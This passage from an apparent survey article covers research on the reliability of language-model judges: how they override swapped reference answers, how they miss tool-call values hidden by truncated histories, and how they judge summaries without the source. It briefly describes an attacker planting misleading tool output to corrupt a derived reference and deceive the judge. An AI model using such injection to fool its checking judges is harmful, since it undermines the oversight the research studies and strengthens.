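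Leniency can also make the gap a misleading measure of quality, because it lowers accuracy with either reference. On SciQ with plausible swaps, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of only 9.2 points, compared with 22.0 for GPT-4o. But it was less accurate than GPT-4o with both the right reference (73.2% against 99.1%) and the swapped one (64.0% against 77.1%). Even with the right reference, it accepted more than half of the plausible false answers.

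### Whether stored knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues attribute the overriding to parametric knowledge. The best of their several kinds of evidence comes from varying how famous the replacement person is. For questions whose answer is a person, they replaced the reference with one of the 50 most-viewed or 50 least-viewed people in PopQA, measured by Wikipedia visits. For example, the actor who played the Elephant Man changes from John Hurt to Dwayne Johnson. All the judges had larger gaps with the famous names, on both datasets with enough such questions (359 in NQ-Open and 585 in PopQA). The questions and the true answers stayed the same, so the difference must come from the judges' parametric knowledge about the replacement. A judge can use that knowledge to rule out Dwayne Johnson, but can't easily do the same for someone who rarely appears in its training data.

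FreshQA labels each question as never-changing, slow-changing or fast-changing, and the results by label point the same way, with the smallest gaps for fast-changing facts. Models probably have weaker or older information about these facts, so they accept the reference more readily. However, the groups contain different questions, and a swapped answer may simply look less absurd for a recent count or the current holder of a title than for a fixed scientific fact.

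The researchers also asked each judge the questions without a reference, kept the cases in which its answer differed from the original reference, and used its answer as the new reference. The gap on NQ-Open then fell to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can follow the grading procedure reliably and fail only when the reference conflicts with their own knowledge.

On these questions, the original reference conflicts with the judge's belief. If judges generally preferred their own beliefs, they should have graded worse with the original reference than with their own answer, making the gap negative, but they graded about equally well with both. One explanation is that the judge had got these questions wrong, so it held its answer weakly and would follow either reference. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For a word meaning the separation of church and state, the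 reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The result fits the idea that judges override a reference only when they firmly know the answer, but it is weak evidence because the test didn't cover firm beliefs.

### Prompts that enforce the reference

If an ambiguous prompt were the main problem, a clearer one should fix it. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives on GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt includes a warning that the gold target may differ from the judge's own knowledge and a rule against using outside knowledge to dispute it. The worked-examples prompt includes the goalkeeper question with all three references and the right grade for each. The step-by-step prompt has the judge give up to five points of reasoning before the grade, and the fourth method takes a majority vote over several such runs. The table gives GPT-4o's gap in points under each prompt.

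| Swap and dataset | Standard | Direct | Worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, NQ-Open | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| Random, SciQ | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| Random, PopQA | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| Random, FreshQA | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| Plausible, NQ-Open | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Plausible, SciQ | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
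| Plausible, PopQA | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Plausible, FreshQA | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct prompt cut the gaps for random swaps by roughly a third but barely changed them for plausible ones. Worked examples had almost no effect, and slightly increased every gap for plausible swaps. Neither result supports the idea that GPT-4o had merely misunderstood the task.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. With random swaps, it reduced the gap on PopQA but widened it on the other three, most of all on SciQ, where the gap grew to 66.2 points. GPT-4o's verdicts there agreed with the swapped reference in at most about a third of cases, so it was now mostly grading by the truth. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell. GPT-4o noted that the reference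 was incorrect and that the candidate repeated the mistake, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked the candidate incorrect.

The researchers read 50 cases like this and found that the judge used its own knowledge in all of them. They had selected cases where the standard prompt gave the verdict they counted as right and step-by-step reasoning did not, so this explains how the reasoning goes wrong but not how often. Reasoning probably helps a judge notice the exact difference between two plausible names, but also gives it a chance to recognize that a reference is absurd.

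Other prompt wordings can widen the gap. With a grading prompt that Kamalloo and colleagues published in 2023, GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points. A developer who copies a prompt from an older paper may therefore get a judge that relies much more on its own knowledge.

Lee and colleagues did not test prompts that keep the judge from solving the question at all. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) used one for mathematics. It tells the judge to copy out the final answer from the key, then the final answer from the student's solution, and then compare the two, without attempting the problem or assessing the working. The judge is given something to copy instead of being asked to disregard something it knows. Whether this would make judges override the key less often is an open question.

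A related approach makes the judge go through the reference point by point. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, cites the swapped-reference results as a reason to experiment with the judging instruction. One test used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers cover several readings, with candidates that contained only half of the full answer. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of these candidates as partial when it split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference, and 87% when it split the reference into claims and looked for each in the candidate.

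The structure of the task evidently affects how closely a judge holds an answer to its reference. However, every reference in this test was correct, and the candidate answers were made by mechanically cutting the benchmark's own answers. Holding judges to the reference also made them stricter. Under the same design, they labelled most answers incomplete when a model had written them in full.

### Size, reasoning and later judges

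Lee and colleagues say that all their judges showed substantial drops and that greater capacity does not solve the problem. Their data support this if capacity means size. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap for Qwen-2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. For Qwen-3 without thinking, it grew from 44.3 at 4 billion to 49.3 at 30 billion. The gap for Llama-3.1 shrank a little with size, from 48.0 to 41.1, but the later Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 59.8. Larger models store more facts that can contradict a reference.

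The claim doesn't hold for GPT-5, the strongest of the thirteen judges. Its largest gap on any dataset, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points, which is too small to call a substantial drop. GPT-5 had written the plausible swaps, which could have helped it, but it did almost as well on the random ones. Training in reasoning also reduced the problem sharply in Qwen-3-30B, without a change in model size. The thinking version cut the SciQ gap from 49.3 to 13.8 points, and its gap on PopQA was under 2 points.

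Reasoning doesn't work for every model. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B still lost 40.0 points on SciQ, only about four fewer than the ordinary version, and prompting GPT-4o to reason widened its gap on the same questions. Perhaps a model with enough training in reasoning goes back to the instructions and so compares the answer with the reference, while GPT-4o's few bullet points go straight to the facts. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

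The prompt tests used GPT-4o, which also makes the remedies look less effective than they might be with other judges. GPT-4o had the largest gap of all thirteen judges in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and swap. A direct instruction might be enough for a judge with a smaller initial gap.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models newer than GPT-5. Later papers that cite it tested other things, and some found that judges followed bad references. *Judges Follow the Reference* reports that judges preferred a visible wrong value to a correct one whose source was hidden. The values were things like vehicle IDs, which a model has no stored knowledge of, so the two findings are compatible. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that judges often followed a faulty record. They conclude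 that how far a model follows a signal depends on the task and the signal's form.

There are also signs that newer judges still depart from the material they are given. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and could return a verdict of "conflicting". On claims where the evidence did conflict, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. The same was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 one-sided verdicts. These judges set aside evidence rather than a reference answer, so the results are weak evidence of how they would treat a swapped reference answer.

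### Whether a judge should follow a reference it takes to be false

The main argument for following the reference answer is that it makes scores predictable. If every judge grades by the same reference, a score means the same thing whichever judge produced it. If judges override the reference whenever they disagree with it, a system's score depends on what the judge knows and can change when the developer upgrades the judge. References do seem to increase agreement between judges. In the study by Shi and colleagues, average agreement between pairs rose from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with one. Following the reference also makes mistakes easier to fix, because a developer who finds an error in it can correct it and rerun the grading.

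Lee and colleagues add that a reference may be right even when the judge can't verify it. Facts change after a model's training ends, some answers differ by region, and some datasets contain counterfactual answers on purpose. In other cases the right answer depends on data the judge has never seen. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* reports, for example, that Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the ground truth in 99.4% of cases when it had the computed answer key for the paper's questions about solar cells. Without the key, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers because it couldn't check statistics about the underlying collection of papers. Trusting the judge over the key would therefore have made the evaluation unreliable.

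Overriding the answer key can protect correct answers from errors in the key. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned human comments on contracts into labels. When a certain string was missing from the metadata, the software labelled the contract as compliant, even if the annotator had written that it was not. One such contract lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system under test noticed the omission, but the judge applied the corrupted label and marked the finding as a false alarm. A sensible judge would have overridden that label, as well as the one in another test case that required the system to report a full stop in an ordinary preamble as a fatal violation.

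Model judges sometimes handle faulty reference answers better than people do. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of conversational systems, reports a case in which the reference answer gave an inconsistent weekday for an event. Two human annotators followed the reference and marked a correct answer wrong. The model judge checked the conversation, saw that the event was on a Saturday, pointed out the problem in the reference and accepted the answer. Its decision to override the reference is much easier to trust because it had the evidence in its input and did not need to rely on memory.

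In other cases the reference is true but too narrow. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one where the judge had ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate chose a more obvious reading and answered that the boy and girl in the story have no names, which the judge accepted. The researchers counted the verdict as an error but found it hard to fault the answer.

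Whether overriding the reference answer helps more often than it hurts depends on whether the reference or the judge is wrong more often. Suppose the reference is wrong on a share e of the questions, the judge's own knowledge is wrong on a share j, and these errors are independent. Overriding at every disagreement then corrects the verdict when only the reference is wrong, which has probability e(1 − j), and makes the verdict wrong when only the judge is wrong, which has probability (1 − e)j. The first probability is larger exactly when e is larger than j.

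Real answer keys for hard questions can contain many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found the reference incorrect or unphysical for 16 of 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, so e would be about 0.16. By overriding the key, a judge that gets 30% of such questions wrong would correct 11% of the verdicts and spoil 25% that would have been right. A judge that gets 5% wrong would correct 15% and spoil 4%. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent of the key's, which is unlikely, since the judge may well get wrong the same questions as the person who wrote the key. A judge could improve the ratio of corrected to spoiled verdicts by overriding only when it is very sure.

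Either kind of error does more harm when the verdicts are used to train a model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers earned a reward. One strict judge without a reference rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training with this judge, the Llama model refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known. A majority vote of five judges did much the same damage, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

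This is a reason to give a judge a reference, to the extent that the reference keeps the judge's doubts out of its verdicts. When the judge saw the reference and used its normal threshold, the trained models did not stop answering questions about any of those capitals. But the harm came from the pattern of the rejections, not their source. Yue and Vance also set the twelve verdicts by hand, using a grader that was as lenient overall as the answer key. Changing those verdicts from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%. If a key's wrong answers were concentrated in one topic, a judge that followed it faithfully could presumably have the same effect.

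A developer could avoid the choice by asking the judge to report separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The score would stay predictable, and a person could review the references the judge questioned. Judges may not readily use such an option, though. When Shah and colleagues let four judges report that a record conflicted with the evidence, only Gemini did so often. Lee and colleagues propose training judges on examples in which the reference contradicts the model's own knowledge, but that would teach judges to follow the reference and would not help anyone find errors in it.

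The experiment can't settle the argument, because every swapped reference in it is false. Each override that lowers a judge's accuracy score is a factually correct verdict, so a perfect fact-checker would score lowest. Overriding is harmful when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is wrong, and the headline results contain almost no such cases. They also show little useful overriding, which would protect correct answers from a wrong reference. GPT-4o, which had a large gap, refused to credit answers that repeated the reference's errors, but it still rejected 85.5% of the true answers on SciQ with random swaps and 93.7% with plausible ones.

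The researchers collected some of the missing cases. GPT-4o's own answer differed from the original reference on 327 of the NQ-Open questions, and GPT-5's on 351. The rate at which these judges rejected candidates that matched the original reference would give a first estimate of harmful overriding, but for these questions the paper reports only the difference in accuracy between the two references, not the accuracies themselves. Someone would also have to check each disagreement, since the judge may have been right and the reference out of date, or both answers may have been acceptable.

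## Tool calls whose correct values the judge cannot see

A language model working as an agent carries out a task in steps, such as finding a hotel and then booking it, by making tool calls. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the procedure. The developer defines each available function in a schema that names and explains its parameters. The model replies with the name of a function and a value for each parameter, called an argument. The developer's program then runs the function and sends the output back to the model.

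Models often get the arguments in tool calls wrong. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 faulty calls from 25 models for a benchmark named FC-RewardBench, and 650 of the calls had an incorrect parameter value. In one, the model set the number of players to 5 instead of 6. Some developers therefore have a judge check each call before the program runs it. If the judge misses an error, the agent may book the wrong room, while a false alarm blocks a correct booking.

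The judge compares a proposed argument with the history of the task, which includes the user's request, the earlier calls and their outputs. Developers often shorten long histories to save money and keep the model focused. OpenAI's *Tool Output Trimmer* replaces older outputs of more than 500 characters with 200-character previews. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends clearing old tool results because an agent rarely needs the raw output again, but warns that heavy compression can lose details that matter later. A judge that reads the same shortened history as the agent has an incomplete reference.

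### A rental car in Perth

*Judges Follow the Reference*, a preprint that Linhai Ma and colleagues released in October 2026, begins with an example of a correct value that the judges could not see. A user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent looks up the locations, searches for cars and then requests the details of the vehicle with the ID 657356933. This ID is correct and comes from the search result, where it appears at character 2,946 of 8,560. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters.

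All four judges rejected the ID. Judges in this study score each argument from 0 to 1 to estimate the probability that its value is correct. Two fast scoring models, CLM and Jev, gave the ID 0.40 and 0.41, which reflects some uncertainty, but Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave it a score close to 0. A person with the same excerpt couldn't have confirmed the ID either, but would have had no reason to be sure it was wrong.

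Ma and colleagues describe this shortened input as what a judge receives in practice, which may be an exaggeration. By default, OpenAI's trimmer leaves everything after the user's second-to-last message untouched. The rental task has only one user message, so the trimmer would have kept the whole search result. But developers can choose stricter settings, and a cut has the same effect whichever tool makes it.

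### Five ways to arrive at a correct value

A correct argument isn't always copied from the history. Ma and colleagues distinguish five "derivation paths". A text-matching program checks them in the order below and assigns each value to the first that fits.

| Path | Where the value comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | The part of the dialogue that the judge sees | "Perth Airport", copied from the request |
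| History-only | The full history, in a part that the judge doesn't see | The vehicle ID |
| Format | The history, after a simple change of form | A date written in a different style |
| Default | The schema, which gives a value for when the user doesn't mention one | Image quality "high", when the user only described the picture |
| No-source | No match under the other four rules | 17:00, when the user asked for 5 in the afternoon |

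The last four paths are "out of view". The name "no-source" can mislead, because the program only compares text and so assigns both sensible inferences and pure inventions to this path. The path also doesn't affect whether a value counts as correct, which depends on the benchmark's own answer.

### Measuring the gap

To compare the paths, the researchers needed a threshold above which a judge accepts a value. A common threshold would have been unfair because judges use the scale differently. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B accepted 80% of the correct arguments at a threshold of 0.002, while CLM did so at 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore gave each judge its own threshold on each benchmark, set so that it accepted exactly 80% of the correct arguments. If A(p) is the share of correct values on path p that the judge accepts at this threshold, the derivation gap is

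gap(p) = A(visible) − A(p).

For example, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 86.57% of the correct visible values in FC-RewardBench but only 50.54% of the correct defaults, a gap of 36.03 points. With this method, every judge wrongly rejects 20% of the correct arguments, and the gap shows how unevenly these false alarms are split between visible values and defaults. It doesn't measure how many errors the judge misses.

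The study used three benchmarks. The researchers took 630 single requests from FC-RewardBench, each with a correct call and a faulty one. These requests have no earlier calls to cut. The rental car example comes from *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,000 multi-step travel tasks using Booking.com functions. Its faulty calls came from 30 models. *FinTrace* (2026) has 800 expert-annotated financial tasks but no faulty arguments, so Ma and colleagues created some using rules, such as shifting a year or swapping a company's ticker symbol.

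The table gives the gap in points for all out-of-view values together and for the most important out-of-view path in each benchmark.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench, all | Defaults | ComplexFuncBench, all | History-only | FinTrace, all | No-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 8.2 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 66.6 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 8.1 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 59.4 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
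| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.3 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 57.1 | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 49.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 32.5 |

Only the 0.6-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The history-only gaps are large. Qwen3-8B's gap of 74.9 points means it rejected at least 209 of the 279 correct history-only values in ComplexFuncBench. At the 80% threshold it rejected about 328 correct values in total, so nearly two-thirds of its false alarms were on history-only values, which make up 17% of the values.

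A judge that rejects one argument may block the whole call. Ma and colleagues gave each call the score of its lowest-scoring part, and in correct calls the lowest-scoring argument was usually one whose correct value the judge couldn't see. In ComplexFuncBench calls that mixed arguments with visible and out-of-view values, this happened 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the judge, compared with 49% expected by chance.

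A gap could be reasonable if out-of-view values were wrong more often than visible ones. That may partly explain the gap on FinTrace, where 97.5% of visible values were correct but only 45% of no-source values were. It can't explain the gap on the other two benchmarks, where out-of-view values were correct at least as often as visible ones. In ComplexFuncBench, 83% of history-only values and 82% of visible values were correct, and in FC-RewardBench, 77% of defaults and 75% of visible values were.

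### Defaults that the judge can see

The FC-RewardBench results show that truncation isn't the only cause. The judges saw the entire request and a schema that stated the default, yet their gaps for correct defaults ranged from 14 to 51 points.

In one case, a user asked for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation. The correct value for the organisation parameter was its default, "Not specified", but Qwen3.8-27B scored it 0.18. The score didn't change when the researchers added a line repeating the default, with a note that the request contained none of the related words. This was the only case that fitted a pattern they had set in advance. Across 142 similar defaults, the extra line changed the acceptance rate by at most 6.2 points for any of the four judges tested.

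The judge could see the default value and the request, but not a statement that the default applied. It could have inferred this, since a user who names no organisation presumably wants all the internships. Ma and colleagues conclude that judges mostly check whether their input states that the proposed value is correct, and don't reliably derive the correct value themselves.

### Hiding the right value and leaving a wrong one

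If judges look for a stated value, they should prefer a wrong value they can see to a right one they can't. To test this, the researchers took 257 correct arguments from FC-RewardBench and moved each value out of the request and into the output of an invented earlier call. The output was a list of eight saved items, and the rewritten request identified the right item by an attribute that no other item had. The right item came second in one version of the list and last in the other, beyond the 1,000-character cut. Both versions had a wrong value visible at the top.

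They measured the result with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. On the paper's scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance. AUROC needs no threshold and, unlike the gap, also takes wrong values into account.

The four judges had AUROCs between 91.89 and 99.88 when they could see the correct item, and between 39.80 and 49.03 when it was cut off. When the researchers counted only the wrong value at the top of the list, the AUROCs fell to between 26.71 and 39.88, so the judges usually preferred the visible wrong value to the hidden correct one. Three of the judges also read the complete list, and their AUROCs returned to between 98.39 and 99.86.

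This is a mistake even though the judges couldn't have known the right value, because the top item lacked the attribute the user asked for and a careful reader would have ruled it out. But the judges did slightly better than chance when the wrong value, like the right one, appeared nowhere in the input. The published figures imply AUROCs of roughly 58 to 70 for those cases.

A judge can seem to detect faults that it cannot see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, introduced faults into the runs of a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. But it flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these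 faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

### Giving the judge the full history

The simplest remedy is to give the judge the full history instead of a truncated one. When Ma and colleagues did this with three judges on ComplexFuncBench, the gap on values that appear only in the history fell from 57.1 to 3.4 points for Qwen3.8-27B and from 74.9 to 12.0 for Qwen3-8B.

The full history didn't help with no-source values, which a judge has to work out. It lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC on these values from 61.4 to about 47.6. As a result, the model's overall AUROC on ComplexFuncBench was almost the same with the full history (66.9) as with the shortened one (66.8).

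A developer could instead search the history for the proposed value and show the judge only the surrounding text. This is risky because a wrong value may also occur in the history, such as the ID of a different car from the same search result. The researchers tested such excerpts on 59 wrong values that occurred only in the hidden part of the history. CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B each accepted between 28 and 49 of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2, so at least one judge did not generally accept a value just because it occurred in the history.

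### DEREF

The method that Ma and colleagues propose, DEREF (short for "derived reference"), has a second model write the reference.

1. The second model, called the deriver, receives the request, the full history and the description of one parameter. It doesn't see the proposed value.
2. It writes what the value should be and where in the history it comes from, in no more than three sentences. If the history doesn't settle the value, it says so.
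3. The developer adds this text to the judge's usual shortened input.
4. The judge scores the proposed value as before. If there are several proposals for the same argument, they share one reference.

In the rental example, the deriver wrote that the vehicle ID should be 657356933 and that it came from the car search results. All four judges then accepted the ID, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from about 0 to 1.

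The deriver in the main experiments was Qwen3.8-27B, which reasoned at length before writing. The table compares AUROCs on ComplexFuncBench, where DEREF helped most.

| Judge | Shortened history | Full history | RevisEval | DEREF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4 | not tested | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| Jev | 75.0 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8 | 66.9 | 81.8 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9 | 85.5 | 93.5 | 95.1 |

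DEREF improved on the shortened history for every judge on every benchmark. Averaged over the four judges, it added 17.1 points on ComplexFuncBench, 7.9 on FC-RewardBench and 5.0 on FinTrace. The judges accepted between 51% and 66% of the 185 correct defaults without DEREF, and between 73% and 86% with it.

DEREF was less successful at removing the derivation gap. On history-only values, Qwen3.8-27B still had a gap of 26.2 points with DEREF, compared with 3.4 with the full history. The other two judges that read the full history also had smaller gaps with it than with DEREF. But Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3-8B separated right from wrong history-only values better with DEREF. The full history probably raises the scores of wrong values too, since it also contains them. On FinTrace, DEREF barely changed the gap for no-source values.

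### Comparison with RevisEval

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the closest competitor, a method designed for open-ended writing. A model first revises the answer under review, and the judge then uses the revised version as its reference. A request for a story has many good answers, so a fixed reference can make a judge mark down a good story just for being different. A revised version stays close to the answer under review, so the differences between them should mostly be improvements. In the original study, GPT-4 judged stories worse with human-written references than with no reference, and slightly better with revised ones.

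A tool call usually has one right value, but a model revising a proposed call can fail to correct a wrong one. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B revise each proposed call after reading the full history. It left 17% of the wrong arguments unchanged in ComplexFuncBench and 21% in FC-RewardBench. DEREF gave the same wrong value in 1% and 8% of cases, respectively.

DEREF's lead over RevisEval in AUROC was modest, averaging between 1.5 and 2.4 points. It scored higher in 10 of the 12 pairings of judge and benchmark, and significantly higher in 8. With Qwen3.8-27B, the best judge on ComplexFuncBench, RevisEval scored marginally higher on the other two benchmarks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a capable model read the whole history and write out a value, which both methods do. When the deriver read only the judge's shortened history, Qwen3.8-27B's AUROC on ComplexFuncBench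 fell from 95.1 to 85.5. Judges that wrote their own references from the shortened history gained at most 3 points.

Hiding the proposed value from the deriver had mixed effects. When the deriver could see the value, DEREF did better on ComplexFuncBench, by 2.7 points on average, but worse on the other two benchmarks. It also missed more errors. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 18.4% of the wrong ComplexFuncBench values when the deriver saw the proposed value and 8.6% when it did not.

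Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain why DEREF works. When Qwen3.8-27B judged directly, with the full history and time to reason, its AUROC on ComplexFuncBench was 90.3. It reached 95.1 when it read a reference from the same model and didn't reason. The model evidently did better when it generated a value in one step and compared it with the proposal in another.

### When the derived reference is wrong

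A deriver can make mistakes, so Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong references. In references that named the correct value, they replaced it with a wrong value for the same argument and left the rest of the text unchanged. The test covered 332 arguments from ComplexFuncBench, 417 from FC-RewardBench and 500 from FinTrace.

On the first two benchmarks, where the wrong values were real mistakes by models, all four judges followed the change. At a threshold of 0.5, they accepted correct values 15 to 57 points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. Their AUROCs fell from a range of 92.2 to 99.9 to a range of 42.6 to 77.9.

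One request was to set an alarm for 5 in the afternoon. The altered reference gave the value as 15:00 but still quoted "5 in the afternoon" as its source. Qwen3.8-27B's score for 17:00 fell from 0.99 to almost 0, and its score for 15:00 rose from almost 0 to 0.99. The other three judges also reversed both verdicts. The judges could see the request, so they had enough information to reject the reference. This shows that a judge can follow a reference that contradicts its own quotation, although such a complete reversal was rare, occurring in 14 of 749 arguments.

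The effect was weaker on FinTrace. Acceptance of wrong values rose by no more than 20 points, and the AUROCs stayed between 80.3 and 99.8. The judges had rejected nearly all of these rule-made wrong values before the swap, so the values were probably too easy to recognise as wrong. Acceptance of correct values still fell by 26 to 73 points for three judges, but by only 3 for Jev. A bad reference on FinTrace therefore mainly made judges reject correct values, while on the other benchmarks it also made them accept many wrong ones.

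These judges followed the reference much more often than GPT-4o did when given swapped answers to factual questions. A lack of stored knowledge may explain this for vehicle IDs, but not for the alarm, which requires only an understanding of the 24-hour clock. Perhaps the judges followed the reference because it came with an explanation, or because small models that answer immediately don't check the explanation. The study didn't test these possibilities separately.

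Since a wrong reference overturns so many verdicts, an attacker could plant misleading text in a tool's output, causing the deriver to produce a wrong reference that deceives the judge. Ma and colleagues recommend storing each reference with its verdict so that a reviewer can see the reason for the verdict, and leaving high-stakes calls to a person or to a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

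### Several right answers, long histories and larger judges

The benchmarks probably make any method that names a single expected value look better than it would in live use. When a search for New York returned several location IDs, ComplexFuncBench's annotators deleted all but one so that only one path was valid. A live search may return five cars that suit the user equally well. A deriver that named one could lead the judge to reject the other four, much as GPT-4o rejected good answers that differed from the fire agency's replies. The study can't measure this because the benchmarks accept only one value for each argument.

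DEREF also takes much longer than an ordinary verdict. On one graphics processor, the deriver took an average of 2.4 seconds to write a reference for FC-RewardBench and 7.3 seconds for ComplexFuncBench, while Qwen3.8-27B needed about a tenth of a second or less to judge with it. The extra time is easier to justify when an agent proposes many versions of the same call, because they can share the references. A judge that checks a single call before it runs needs a new reference for every argument. The deriver's input was also limited to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and the researchers dropped the oldest tool outputs when a history exceeded that. In an agent's run of several hours, the deriver itself would have an incomplete history.

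*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) discusses a different remedy, in which the judge looks for evidence itself, for example by opening files or running code. Such a judge could fetch the rest of the car search, but only if it noticed the cut, and the judges in these experiments showed little sign of recognising that something was missing.

None of the judges was a leading commercial model. The largest of known size had 27 billion parameters, and the size of Jev isn't public. The open models had their reasoning turned off in the main experiments. With reasoning on, Qwen3.8-27B still had gaps of 13 to 29 points for out-of-view values, depending on the benchmark. A stronger model might well recognise when a default applies, but it couldn't recover an ID cut from its input. It also might not resist a wrong reference, since GPT-5 followed swapped reference answers more closely than the older models did.

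## Summaries and retrieved answers judged with a missing, wrong or substitute source

A judge that checks a summary or a search assistant's answer needs the article or passages it is based on, but developers don't always supply them. General-purpose judges usually see only the request and the answer, sometimes with a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a preprint from October 2026, Nitish Kumar, Prateik Pothuneedi and Greg Bandak measured how much worse judges do without the source and whether other material can replace it.

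One example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of assistants' answers based on retrieved passages, in which human annotators have marked the errors. A user asked how much it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500. The same reply would have been right if the passages had contained no cost information, so no judge could have told from the reply alone whether it was correct.

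The researchers used seven public datasets and changed what the judge saw while keeping the model and the scoring the same. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025. The three researchers, who work for the company Hosho, recorded their predictions in its private repository, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. They split the predictions into 83 clauses with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their thresholds, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a theory of regulation failed, but the broad comparisons between judges with and without the source mostly held.

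### Three judges without and with the source

One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 0.775 and 0.795 with the document and between 0.565 and 0.587 without it, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored only 0.012 higher without the document. Gemini had the top score when the document was included.

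On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote the faulty text. The F1 score combines the share of the text marked by annotators that a judge quoted with the share of the judge's quotations that annotators had marked.

| Judge | LLM-AggreFact, no document (balanced accuracy) | RAGTruth, no source (F1) | RAGTruth, with source (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.575 | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
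| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.587 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most expensive judge did worse without the source than the cheapest judge did with it. A better model helped when the source was provided, as Opus then had a clear lead on RAGTruth.

Judges without the source were too lenient on the second-floor reply, but more often they complained too much. On RAGTruth answers with no marked errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text, compared with 25% to 57% when they had the source. On LLM-AggreFact, giving Gemini the document reduced its false alarms from 43% to 15% of the supported claims. The balanced accuracies imply that it also caught more of the unsupported claims, up from about 58% to 74%. The setup probably encourages complaints, because the prompt lists kinds of error to look for and a free-text complaint counts if it appears in any of three runs.

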